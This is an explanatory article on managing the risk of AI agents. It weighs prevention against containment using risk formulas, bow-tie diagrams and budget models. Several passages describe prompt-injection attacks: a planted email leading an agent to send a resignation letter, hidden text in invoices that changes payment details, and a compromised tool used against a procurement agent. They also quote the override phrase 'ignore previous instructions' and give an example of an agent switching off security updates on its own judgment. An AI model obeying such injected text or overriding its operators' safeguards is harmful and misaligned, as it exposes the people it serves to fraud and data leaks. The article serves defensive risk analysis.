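# Impact containment and prevention in risk management when incidents cannot be ruled out

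## Risk, prevention and containment

Risk management means identifying possible harms, judging how serious they are and deciding what to do about them. There are two broad ways to lower a risk. Prevention makes an unwanted event less likely, and containment limits the harm if it happens. In a warehouse, a smoking ban helps prevent fires and sprinklers help contain them. Most organisations do both and argue about the proportions. That argument changes when nobody can reduce the chance of the event to zero, because some events will then happen despite any amount of prevention.

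AI agents have made this old question pressing. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps with little human review. For example, a company might have an agent read and summarise its incoming mail, file invoices and draft replies. The agent could also open the company's files and send messages on its own.

### Probability times impact, and what it leaves out

Engineers often define risk as a product. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from a Dutch engineering textbook, gives it as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences:

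$$R = p \times d$$

If *p* is a probability per year and *d* is damage in euros, then *R* = *p* × *d* is an average loss in euros per year. Prevention lowers *p*, containment lowers *d*, and halving either one halves the risk. Official definitions use the same two quantities but do not specify multiplication. The US standards institute NIST, in *Framing Risk* (2023), calls risk a "composite measure" of probability and consequences. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity.

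The looser wording has a point. Suppose the email agent has two faults. It misfiles invoices, and sorting them out costs €10,000 of staff time every year without fail. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that it sends the customer database to a stranger, which would cost €10 million. The products are equal:

- Misfiled invoices: 1 × €10,000 = €10,000 a year
- Leaked database: 0.001 × €10,000,000 = €10,000 a year

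No finance director would treat these as the same risk. The company can budget for the invoices. The leak never actually costs its average of €10,000, and in almost every year it costs nothing. But there is about a 2 percent chance that it happens at least once in twenty years, and a single leak may be enough to put the company out of business.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the product on exactly this ground and proposed saying "probability *and* consequence" instead. On their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set:

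$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

An analyst draws the set as a "risk curve" by sorting the scenarios by damage and plotting, for each level of damage, the chance of losing at least that much. The misfiled invoices and the leak have the same average loss but very different curves. The curve for the invoices starts at 100% and drops to zero just above €10,000. The curve for the leak starts at 1 in 1,000 and stays there up to €10 million.

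Kaplan and Garrick also allowed damage to have several dimensions, such as lives and property, and they added a row to the list for scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, which needs a probability like any other. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) later gave the example of a fire with a likelihood of 0.01 percent, whose consequences include 100,000 dollars of damage, two injuries and embarrassment. Embarrassment has no obvious numerical value to multiply by that likelihood. The product of probability and damage is a decent guide to small, frequent, independent losses, because they average out, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters, and fear of rare disasters drives much of the debate about agents.

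### How an agent goes wrong

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent as a language model with tools, outside data sources, memory and planning routines. Unlike a chatbot, which needs a person to act on its answers, an agent can use these additions to carry out a bad decision itself.

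Agents can make some of those bad decisions without an attacker. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which might switch off security updates because they require restarts. The email agent could also attach the wrong file to a reply.

Other failures come from prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an AI model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. David C explains why this is possible in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A developer combines the application's instructions and outside content into a single prompt. The model predicts the next fragment of text from the whole prompt, and nothing inside the model firmly marks one part as a command and another as data. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that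 contains a hidden line telling it to approve the candidate, the model may follow that line. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, only a way to get text to the model. With an email agent, anyone who knows its email address can do this by sending a message.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that begins with a malicious email planted in a user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent finds the planted email, treats its contents as authoritative, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI found this attack with its own automated attacker and then trained the agent to resist it.

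Criminals are trying similar things. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes real messages analysed by the security company Barracuda. One was an invoice email with hidden text instructing the AI summarising it to add a fake priority item that changed a supplier's payment details. The attacker hoped an employee would then wire them money. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so the report does not show how often a company should expect such an attack.

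In all these cases, the agent attempts a harmful action, whether through error, misaligned goals or an attacker's influence. That attempt is an *agent failure*, and "incident" means the same thing when it is applied to an agent and no other event is named. Whether the attempt causes harm, and how much, depends on what the agent can access and what safeguards are in place.

### The bow-tie diagram and the choice of event

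Safety engineers' standard picture of prevention and containment is the bow-tie diagram. Lines run from causes on the left to a single event in the middle, then fan out to its possible consequences on the right. Barriers drawn across the lines represent any safeguards that stop the event or reduce its consequences. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2022), guidance from the UN's civil aviation body, traces the left half to fault trees, which work backwards from a breakdown to its causes, and the right half to event trees, which work forwards to its outcomes. The oil and gas, mining and aviation industries adopted the method between the 1990s and the 2010s.

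The two halves of a bow-tie diagram match the two factors in the risk formula, likelihood and consequence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, describes preventive barriers as lowering the likelihood of a hazardous release or exposure, and "mitigative" barriers as limiting the consequences of one that has already begun. Mitigation, recovery and containment are near-synonyms here. Researchers have also used bow-ties to study the risks of AI agents. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), they had developers who build agents place one risk at the centre of a bow-tie and fill in its causes, consequences and controls.

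The event in the middle is usually a loss of control rather than the accident itself. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Top event* gives a motorway example in which the central event is losing control of the car. In *Chapter 14 Annex D*, Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) uses an engine failure, which is unsafe but leaves the crew some time to act. The barriers on the right work during that time.

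The analyst chooses where to put the event. ICAO note that there is no agreed definition of a good central event and that "any event can be taken". The UK Civil Aviation Authority advise moving it left or right until the diagram covers the area of interest. This is sensible advice for drawing a diagram, but moving the event can change whether a safeguard is labelled prevention or containment.

Take the email agent again. An attacker writes to it with an instruction to forward the customer database, and the company's mail server has a rule that blocks the agent's messages to outside addresses. If the central event is "the agent obeys a malicious email", the block acts after the event and is containment. If the central event is "data leaves the company", the same block acts before the event and is prevention. Moving the event further left turns even the training of the model into containment:

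| Safeguard | Event: a malicious email reaches the agent | Event: the agent obeys it | Event: data leaves the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering incoming mail | Prevention | Prevention | Prevention |
| Training the model to ignore instructions in mail | Containment | Prevention | Prevention |
| Blocking the agent's outgoing mail | Containment | Containment | Prevention |
| Changing passwords that were in the leaked files | Containment | Containment | Containment |

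Much of the disagreement over agents comes from this ambiguity. Two engineers may want the same rule on the same mail server, even though one argues that prevention has failed and companies must contain their agents, while the other answers that the whole point is to prevent breaches.

The probability of an incident also depends on which event counts as the incident. Suppose the agent obeys 1 in 100 malicious emails, and the block misses 1 in 1,000 forbidden messages. Data then leaves the company once per 100,000 malicious emails. Even if "the risk cannot go below 1 percent" is true of the agent obeying a malicious email, the risk of a leak can therefore be far lower.

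That multiplication assumes that the block fails independently of the agent, which may not be true. DASA require any barrier to be independent, and point out that a system which needs engine power doesn't protect against engine failure. By the same reasoning, a mail rule that the agent has permission to edit offers little protection against the agent. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one cause defeats several barriers at once.

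According to ICAO, the bow-tie method works best for hardware and simple systems with little software or human involvement, relies on the assumption that accidents run in a straight line from cause to effect, and risks oversimplifying highly automated systems. An agent is close to the worst case in each of these respects. The diagram is useful for keeping track of which event is under discussion and which barriers are on each side of it, but much less useful as a full account of how an agent can fail.

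### Harm that nobody can undo

Two consequences on the right of the diagram can cost the same but differ in whether anyone can reverse them. If the email agent archives the wrong conversation, an employee can restore it in a minute, but if the agent sends the customer database to a stranger, the stranger may have copied the file before anyone notices. Leaked data and deaths are the standard examples of irreversible harm.

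In many cases, whether harm can be undone depends as much on time and preparation as on the action itself. A bank can sometimes recall a payment within hours of sending it. Deleted mail can be recovered only if there is a backup. A leaked password loses its value once its owner changes it, but a leaked medical history keeps its value permanently.

Some containment measures repair damage afterwards, and others limit the *blast radius*, meaning everything a single failure can reach, such as records, accounts, money or machines. Irreversible harm cannot be repaired, so a barrier has to act between the agent's attempt and the harm itself. With software, that may leave only a fraction of a second. ASD's ACSC therefore recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that a person approve high-impact actions before the agent carries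 them out. Reversibility also matters under Article 3 of the AI Act, where a disruption of critical infrastructure counts in itself as a "serious incident" only if it is serious and irreversible.

### Two meanings of "never zero"

People who say that the chance of an incident cannot be zero may mean that zero is impossible in principle, or only that nobody has achieved it yet.

Kaplan and Garrick held the stronger view about risk in general. They separated a hazard, which is a source of danger, from the risk it poses. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, and crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is not. They wrote this symbolically:

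$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{hazard}}{\text{safeguards}}$$

Adding safeguards can make the risk as small as anyone likes, but "never, as a matter of principle" zero. The fraction illustrates this but does not prove it. It also allows the risk to reach zero if the numerator, the hazard, is zero, just as someone who stays ashore will not drown at sea. The equivalent for the email agent is *hazard removal*, which takes away the ability to perform a harmful action so that no agent failure can lead to it. An agent with no means of sending anything out of the company cannot leak the database, whatever instructions arrive in its inbox. Somebody else must then send the mail, and Kaplan and Garrick insisted that the alternative course of action also needs a risk analysis.

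Other statements about zero describe the current state of the art. David C's comparison with SQL injection shows the difference. In that older attack, someone types a database command into an ordinary web form and the database runs it. Such attacks peaked around 2010, after years of breaches, and are now rare because developers adopted parameterised queries, which separate commands from data so that the database engine can never run the data. The earlier failure rate was high because of how people built websites, not because of any law of computing.

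It is less clear whether prompt injection is unavoidable in principle. David C argues, tentatively, that it may never get a comparable fix, but his argument concerns how current models work, and a different design might restore the missing boundary. A more fundamental difficulty is that an email agent whose job includes doing what customers ask cannot ignore every request it finds in an email. It has to judge which ones to follow, and it can judge wrongly. Better training should make these errors rarer, but it is difficult to see what would guarantee that there are none, short of giving the agent a narrower job.

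A company deciding what to deploy this year faces a *probability floor*, the lowest incident probability that available prevention can reach while the system remains in use. The floor drops if someone invents a better defence, and switching the agent off does not count as reaching zero. The company does not have to settle whether ruling out incidents is impossible or just not possible yet, but that difference matters a great deal in a forecast about agents ten years from now.

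A clean test record also does not show that a system cannot fail. In Kaplan's example, if a hundred laboratory animals receive a dose and none falls ill, the true rate of illness is probably not high, but the experiment does not show how low it is. Similarly, an agent that obeys 1 malicious email in 100 has about a 37 percent chance of passing 100 independent test emails without a failure. Tests also measure only how frequently the agent fails against attacks the testers thought of. The company needs what Kaplan and Garrick call a probability, a degree of confidence, about next year, when attackers will have had time to think of other attacks.

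## How a probability floor changes the risk equation

A company that cannot eliminate the chance of an AI agent failure still has to decide how far to reduce it and how much to spend on limiting the damage instead. The economics paper *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes *self-protection*, which lowers the probability of a loss, as a burglar alarm does, from *self-insurance*, which reduces the size of the loss, as a safe does.

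Self-protection is another term for prevention. Self-insurance is roughly containment, though a little broader. In *Self-Protection and Self-Insurance for General Risk Models via a BSDE Approach*, Ceci and Cretarola (2025) count money held in reserve as self-insurance, although it makes a loss easier to bear without reducing it. Courbage, Rey and Treich, in *Prevention and precaution*, use "prevention" for both self-protection and self-insurance.

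Whether a measure counts as self-protection or containment depends on the chosen event, as in a bow-tie diagram. Ceci and Cretarola list smoke detectors under self-protection, although detectors respond only once there is smoke. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, counts access controls as self-protection because the event there is a loss from a cyberattack. If the event is an agent failure, the same controls are containment.

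Ehrlich and Becker also studied how both activities interact with bought insurance. According to Ceci and Cretarola's summary, bought insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so people do more to limit their losses when premiums rise. Self-protection, however, can fall when premiums rise. Chong leaves out bought insurance because it may be unavailable, expensive or full of exclusions for risks such as cyberattacks. The model below also leaves it out.

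### Splitting a budget between prevention and containment

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A company runs an email agent for a year, and the event is an agent failure: the agent attempts something harmful with the customer database. The company spends *x* on prevention and *y* on containment, and wants to minimise the expected loss plus the spending:

$$C(x,y) = p(x)\,L(y) + x + y$$

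The probability of a failure and the loss from one both fall as spending rises:

$$p(x) = p_0 + (p_1 - p_0)e^{-ax}, \qquad L(y) = L_0e^{-by}$$

With no spending, the probability is $p_1$ and the loss is $L_0$. Prevention can reduce only the part of the probability above the floor $p_0$. The constants *a* and *b* measure how effective each kind of spending is.

Apart from the floor, the prevention curve is standard. In the model that Gordon and Loeb introduced in 2002, security spending lowers the probability of a breach with diminishing returns. One of the two curves they used is this exponential with $p_0 = 0$. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) reviews their model.

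This example uses $100,000 as the unit of money, with *a* = 2, *b* = 1, $p_1$ = 0.10 and $L_0$ = 100. The company starts with a 10 percent yearly chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $1 million. The first $100,000 spent on prevention removes 86 percent of the probability above the floor. The same sum spent on containment removes 63 percent of the loss. Without a floor, prevention would reduce the expected loss more for the same money.

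At the best split, the last dollar spent on each lever saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. That gives two conditions:

$$a(p - p_0)L = 1, \qquad b\,pL = 1$$

Dividing one by the other gives

$$p = \frac{a}{a-b}\,p_0, \qquad pL = \frac{1}{b}$$

With these numbers, the company should stop spending on prevention when the probability of an incident falls to twice the floor, and accept a remaining expected loss of $100,000. More prevention could lower the probability further, but it reduces only the part above the floor, and that part shrinks with every dollar spent. Containment reduces the whole expected loss, including the part that comes from the floor. In this example, prevention is twice as effective per dollar on the part it can reduce, so it stops being the better buy once the floor makes up half of the remaining probability.

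The solution holds only where neither spending figure would be negative, so the floor falls into one of three ranges. Below 0.5 percent, the company spends all the money on prevention. Between 0.5 and 5 percent, it splits the money between prevention and containment, and from 5 percent upwards it spends everything on containment.

| Floor | Spent on prevention | Spent on containment | Chance of a failure | Loss if it happens | Total cost | Total cost with prevention alone |
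|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $150,000 | $0 | 0.5% | $10 million | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.5% | $147,000 | $0 | 1% | $10 million | $247,000 | $247,000 |
| 1% | $110,000 | $69,000 | 2% | $5 million | $279,000 | $295,000 |
| 2% | $69,000 | $139,000 | 4% | $2.5 million | $308,000 | $389,000 |
| 5% | $0 | $230,000 | 10% | $1 million | $330,000 | $665,000 |

At a floor of 1 percent, a company that ignores containment pays only $16,000 more than it needs to. At 5 percent it pays twice as much. So the strength of the case for containment depends on how high the floor is, not just on whether one exists.

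According to the table, a new defence that lowered the floor from 2 percent to 0.5 percent would save this company about $60,000 a year. The company would then spend only on prevention, instead of mostly on containment.

Gordon and Loeb showed that, for both of their curves, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/*e*, about 37 percent, of the expected loss. With a floor under the exponential curve, the same limit applies only to the part of the loss that prevention can remove. If the floor is 5 percent, prevention cannot remove half of the $1 million expected loss, so it is never worth spending more than about $184,000 on a prevention product, however effective the product is.

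### What depends on the curves

Both thresholds depend on the numbers chosen. Prevention stops being worth buying when the floor reaches 5 percent, half the starting probability, because it can then at best halve the probability of an incident. Containment becomes worth buying at a floor of 0.5 percent because the potential loss is $10 million. If the loss were $100 million, the threshold would be 0.05 percent.

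The model also assumes that prevention is more effective per dollar than containment. If *b* were larger than *a*, all the money would go to containment even without a floor. A company could then correctly choose containment but attribute the choice to a floor, when the real reason was that backups are cheap.

A more serious assumption is that enough spending on containment can reduce the loss to almost nothing. That may be reasonable for deleted files, but not for a leaked medical history. Suppose containment can at best halve the loss, from $10 million to $5 million, and the probability floor is 2 percent. The best plan is then to spend about $133,000 on prevention and $25,000 on containment, compared with $69,000 and $139,000 in the table. A floor under the loss therefore shifts spending back towards prevention, countering the effect of the probability floor.

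The model also simplifies by adding the costs of prevention and recovery together. Chong points out that the two may compete for the same staff and budget, so doing more of one makes the other more expensive. They may also share the cost of a single upgrade, which makes both cheaper.

Whatever the exact curves, the return on prevention must fall to zero as the probability of an incident approaches its floor, $p_0$. Containment still has a return at that point if spending can reduce the loss further, because each dollar taken off the loss from an incident lowers the expected loss by at least $p_0$ dollars.

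### More caution can mean less prevention

So far the company has cared only about its average cost, but a company that a single leak could bankrupt ought to be more careful. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) showed that more risk-averse people do more self-insurance, but not necessarily more self-protection.

The reason is easiest to see in the worst case. If the company spends $100,000 on prevention and the agent fails anyway, it loses $10.1 million in total instead of $10 million. If it spends the $100,000 on containment and the agent fails, it loses about $3.8 million in total. Prevention makes the worst outcome less likely but slightly more expensive, because the amount spent on prevention is added to the full loss.

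If prevention could bring the probability of an incident to zero, a company that cared only about its worst outcome might spend heavily on it. With any floor above zero, the same company would spend nothing on prevention, because the worst outcome would remain possible regardless. Hardly any company should follow this rule, since it treats a floor of one in a billion like a floor of one in ten. But the more weight a company gives to its worst outcome, the closer it comes to following it.

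For less extreme preferences, the starting probability matters. Hofmann, in *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving*, finds that when people can also save, those who are more risk-averse always choose more self-insurance, but choose more self-protection only if the probability of loss is small enough. Part of the intuition is that the variance of a single possible loss, $p(1-p)L^2$, is largest at a probability of one half. Cutting the probability from 2 percent to 1 percent therefore makes the year's loss more predictable, while cutting it from 90 percent to 80 percent makes the loss less predictable, so a cautious buyer may not want to pay for the second reduction.

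According to *The Self-Protection Problem* (Peter, 2025), the function that a buyer of self-protection tries to maximise need not be concave, even with only one possible loss. A plan that no small change would improve may therefore still not be the best one. The curves in the illustration above happen to avoid this problem, but a company using its own data would also have to compare very different plans, including ones that spend nothing on one of the levers.

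### Small failure rates over many tasks

A yearly failure probability of 10 or even 60 percent may sound far too high for a tool that anyone would deploy. But developers tend to measure failure rates per task or per attack, and an agent may carry out thousands of tasks a year. If each task fails with probability *h*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *T* tasks is

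$$P = 1 - (1-h)^T$$

If a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year and the agent's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure during the year is 63 percent. To keep that chance at 1 percent, the company would need an agent that fails about once in a million tasks.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, use the same formula in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* to calculate the chance of a failure over the steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. They correctly conclude that risk grows with autonomy, but they mistakenly write that doubling the number of steps raises the probability "super-linearly" when *h* is small. If the chance over *T* steps is *q*, the chance over 2*T* steps is $2q - q^2$, which is less than double. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, going from 100 steps to 200 raises the chance of a failure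 from 0.995 percent to 1.980 percent.

The formula applies to whichever event *h* describes. If each failure is an attempt to email out the database, and the mail-server rule described earlier independently misses 1 in 1,000 attempts, the chance of a leak over the same 10,000 tasks is only about 0.1 percent. Anyone quoting a floor for agents therefore needs to give both the event and the number of tasks.

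More use also raises the yearly floor. If the company gives its agent ten times as many tasks, small yearly probabilities of an incident, including the floor, rise almost tenfold, even though the agent is no worse at any single task. In the two-lever model, this can move a company from the range where prevention alone is best into the range where it should split its budget.

Assuming that failures are independent is a strong assumption. Callegaro and colleagues cite evidence that cyberattacks arrive in bursts, for example after someone discovers a vulnerability, and use a model in which each attack temporarily makes another more likely. If an agent does 10,000 tasks a year and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, it averages one failure a year and has about a 63 percent chance of at least one. If its failures instead come in groups of ten, the average is still one a year,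 but the chance of any failure in a year falls to about 10 percent. Whether this is better or worse for the company depends on whether it can cope with ten failures at once.

### When one attack worsens every factor

The two-lever model has another convenient feature, which is that probability and loss don't affect each other. Nagaraj and Lee argue that for agents they do. They begin with the formula banks use for expected losses on loans, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the money lost in a default and the amount exposed. Their version for agents is

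$$EH \approx PHA \times SGH \times BR$$

where *EH* is expected harm, *PHA* is the probability of a harmful action, *SGH* is the severity of the harm if there is one, and *BR* is the blast radius. Prevention lowers the probability. Containment works on the other two factors, by repairing damage or by restricting what the agent can reach.

Severity depends on how much of the harm somebody can reverse:

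$$SGH = \text{magnitude} \times (1-\psi)$$

Here ψ is recoverability, the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of putting it right once detected. Suppose the email agent pays false invoices, the company notices 90 percent of them in time, and the bank recovers the payment for 80 percent of those. Recoverability is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72 percent, and the company loses 28 percent of the money on average. It cannot get a payment back if it fails to notice it in time or if the bank cannot recover it.

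Multiplying averages in this way works if the factors vary independently, but an attack can worsen all three at once. The attacker raises the probability by getting the agent to take harmful actions, and may lower recoverability by deleting logs or moving the money on before anyone reacts. The attacker can also enlarge the blast radius by gaining further permissions or using ones the agent had but rarely needed. Banks call this kind of correlation *wrong-way risk*.

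For example, suppose each of the three factors is 1 in half of all cases and 3 in the other half. Each averages 2, so the product of the averages is 8. But if all three are high in the same cases, the average of their product is (1 + 27)/2 = 14.

Nagaraj and Lee demonstrate the effect in a simulation of a customer-service agent with access to money and data. They ran 500,000 sessions of twelve steps each, with attacks in 3 percent of them. An attack raised the chance of a financially harmful action at each step from 0.4 percent to 18 percent. Over twelve steps, the chance of at least one such action rises from about 5 percent to about 91 percent. Attacks also reduced recoverability from 85 percent to 25 percent, and the blast radius grew two and a half times.

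The true expected loss was $1,775 per session. Multiplying the factors' averages as if they were independent gave $838, less than half the true figure. Attacks accounted for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions.

Nagaraj and Lee chose these figures to illustrate the structure and did not take them from a real deployment, so the factor of two is not an estimate for any actual agent. But a company can underestimate its losses in an attack if it calculates its recovery rate from its agent's ordinary mistakes. In this simulation, such a company would expect to lose 15 percent of the money involved but would lose 75 percent in an attack.

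Some evidence from real breaches also links frequency and severity, though through a different mechanism. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, explain that insurers' standard model multiplies the expected number of claims by their expected size, which is valid if the two are independent. They cite a 2020 study by Sun, Xu and Zhao that found a positive dependence between frequency and severity in hacking breaches at individual firms. The suggested explanation is that firms with strong protection suffer fewer and weaker attacks. This is more encouraging for defenders than the simulation, because it suggests that some spending lowers both factors. The finding doesn't show whether a single attack on an agent raises both.

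### The average of the worst cases

Even a correct average is a poor guide to a rare disaster, as the comparison of misfiled invoices with a leaked database showed, so many companies also look at a percentile. The 99th percentile loss, which banks call value-at-risk, is the amount that losses exceed in no more than 1 percent of cases. It does not depend on the size of the losses beyond that point.

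*Expected shortfall* does depend on them, because it is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 1 percent. If there is a single possible loss *L* with probability *p*, the formula is

$$ES_{99\%} = \min\left(\frac{p}{0.01},\,1\right) L$$

The leaked database had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing €10 million. Its 99th percentile loss is zero, because nothing happens in more than 99 percent of years. Its expected shortfall is €1 million, because the leak occurs in a tenth of the worst 1 percent of years. The misfiled invoices cost €10,000 on either measure. Both risks have the same average loss. The leak looks safer on the 99th percentile, but its expected shortfall is a hundred times larger, which matches how most people would rank the two risks.

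In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation with no containment, the 99th percentile loss was about $17,000 and the expected shortfall about $166,000. As they added human review and measures for undoing damage, the 99th percentile loss fell below their acceptable limit of $2,500, but the expected shortfall never did.

The simulation included rare, irreversible transfers of around $80,000. However much review the company bought, about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still ended in one that the reviewer missed. That rate is the probability floor for this event. At $80,000 each, the missed transfers add about $5,000 to the average loss in the worst 1 percent of sessions, which is enough by itself to exceed the limit. Nagaraj and Lee also prove, under stated assumptions, a more general theorem about irreversible harm.

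The choice of measure also changes how a company should split its budget between prevention and containment. Chong studies a company that chooses an incident's probability and the size of its loss, each with a positive minimum, to minimise its spending plus either a percentile loss or an expected shortfall. With a percentile, the best plan never needs both prevention and containment. If the probability floor is higher than the share of cases in the tail, which is 1 percent for a 99th percentile, the best plan contains no prevention, because no available amount can push the loss out of the tail and lower the percentile loss. If the floor is lower, the company either buys just enough prevention to bring the probability down to 1 percent and ignores the size of the loss, or leaves the probability alone and buys only containment. With expected shortfall, the best plan can use both.

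The email company's curves show how far apart the results can be. Suppose its floor is 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Company minimises spending plus | Spent on prevention | Spent on containment | Chance of a failure | Loss if it happens | 99th percentile loss | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile loss | $116,000 | $0 | 1% | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Expected shortfall | $345,000 | $69,000 | 0.02% | $5 million | $0 | $100,000 |

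Both plans have a 99th percentile loss of zero. A manager with a percentile target would see only that one plan costs $298,000 more, even though the cheaper plan carries a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 million.

Making failures rarer doesn't change expected shortfall as long as their probability stays above 1 percent, because they still account for all of the worst 1 percent of years. If the floor in this example were 2 percent, the best plan under either measure would be to spend nothing on prevention and $461,000 on containment. The company would then accept a 10 percent chance of a failure costing $100,000. That may be sensible if the loss can be made that small. If it can't, the company should also consider the average loss, which still falls when failures become rarer.

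The inputs are also hard to find. Awiszus and colleagues note that data on cyber losses are scarce and that the threats change quickly. A company can use a month of logs to estimate how often its agent misfiles an invoice, but the expected shortfall depends mostly on events the company may never have seen, so someone has to assume how bad they would be.

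## The case for limiting the impact

A company that has never seen its AI agent fail badly can still work out how bad a failure could be from what the agent has access to. Advocates of containment reason roughly this way. They hold that nobody can promise an agent will never attempt something harmful, so whoever deploys it should choose its access on the assumption that one day it will. They accept that they can't rule out the agent's failure, but still hope to prevent a leak or false payment that could follow from it.

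### Why the fix for SQL injection may not work again

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, builds the argument on his comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. The argument has four steps:

1. SQL injection and several other well-known attacks share a cause: a system handles an attacker's data as if it were an instruction.
2. Engineers could fix those attacks at the root because the machinery treats data and instructions differently. Parameterised queries enforce that separation in databases, and some ARM processors enforce it in memory, which they tag by its purpose.
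3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It takes in one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word.
4. Defences for language models therefore add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They can make prompt injection rarer, but they may never eliminate it.

The defences in the last step include detecting suspicious text, training models to put the developer's instructions first, and marking outside content as data. David C thinks these are worth having, but is wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

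Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* on a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP. Fogel also blames the single sequence of tokens, which gives a model no reliable way to rank its developer's instructions above text that it retrieves. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI has conceded that some attacks on AI browsers will probably persist.

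*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) adds a reason that would hold even if models could perfectly separate commands from data. The most effective attacks now resemble the tricks that fraudsters play on people. Outside researchers reported one message to OpenAI that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and stated that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to send an employee's details to a compliance system. To catch such a message, a filter has to recognise a lie, often without knowing whether there was a meeting or who authorised what.

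Both arguments are good reasons to expect a probability floor above zero for some time, but neither establishes how high it is. In the invented budget example, a company with a floor below 0.5 percent did best by spending nothing on containment. Anyone who argues for limiting the impact first because incidents cannot be ruled out also has to show that the possible loss is large or that the agent will face a great many attempts.

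### The confusable deputy

David C's answer concerns the size of the loss. He suggests that developers treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem rather than a kind of code injection. In a confused deputy problem, someone tricks a system into using special powers that they lack themselves. A human equivalent is a hotel porter with a master key who lets a plausible stranger into someone else's room.

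When an ordinary program can be tricked into misusing its access, developers can usually fix it, for instance by making it check whose permission applies to each request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks no such fix exists for them. A model can get better at detecting illegitimate requests but will never be perfect, so developers have to consider what it can access.

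His rule for agents follows from this. If a system uses tools on the strength of a model's output, the impact of a prompt injection is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The designer sets aside what the model would normally do and imagines handing its tools to the attacker. For the email agent, the answer changes with each addition to its access:

| What the email agent can do | Worst an attacker could do through it |
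|---|---|
| Read one incoming message and draft a reply | Put false text in front of the employee who checks the draft |
| Also search the company's files | Get confidential material into the draft |
| Also send mail to anyone | Send the customer database to a stranger |
| Also pay invoices | Empty the account that the agent pays from |

The model and its chance of obeying a malicious email are the same in every row. This is why David C wants designers to focus more on fixed safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions than on keeping malicious text away from it. He adds that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

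The rule is practical because nobody needs to forecast what attackers will think of. But it can miss harm that depends on a person's actions, as in the invoice attack that Barracuda found, where an employee had to make the payment. The rule also ignores probability, so its result is the same for an agent that obeys one malicious message in ten and for one that obeys one in a million. It helps a company identify which losses it could not survive, but not decide how much to spend on avoiding them.

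### What six cyber agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies gave this position official backing in five countries. Their guidance ends with an instruction to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A company that follows it accepts a slower or less capable agent in return for being able to keep working after a failure, undo the agent's actions and limit how far the damage spreads. The advice applies until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

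ASD's ACSC says that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, and illustrates this with an imagined procurement agent. An organisation deploys the agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

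An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. This gives the attacker all the agent's permissions, so they can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs show a trusted agent performing its usual kinds of action, which delays discovery.

If the agent had only been able to draft purchase orders for a manager to sign, the same compromise could have been almost harmless, producing only some false drafts. Excess access made the loss larger, and harder to reverse because the organisation noticed late. Nagaraj and Lee built the same combination into their simulation, where attacks both enlarged the blast radius and lowered recoverability.

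The scenario is an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often such incidents happen. But it shows that a better model might not have helped much, because the attack came through a compromised tool and the resulting requests may have looked like ordinary work.

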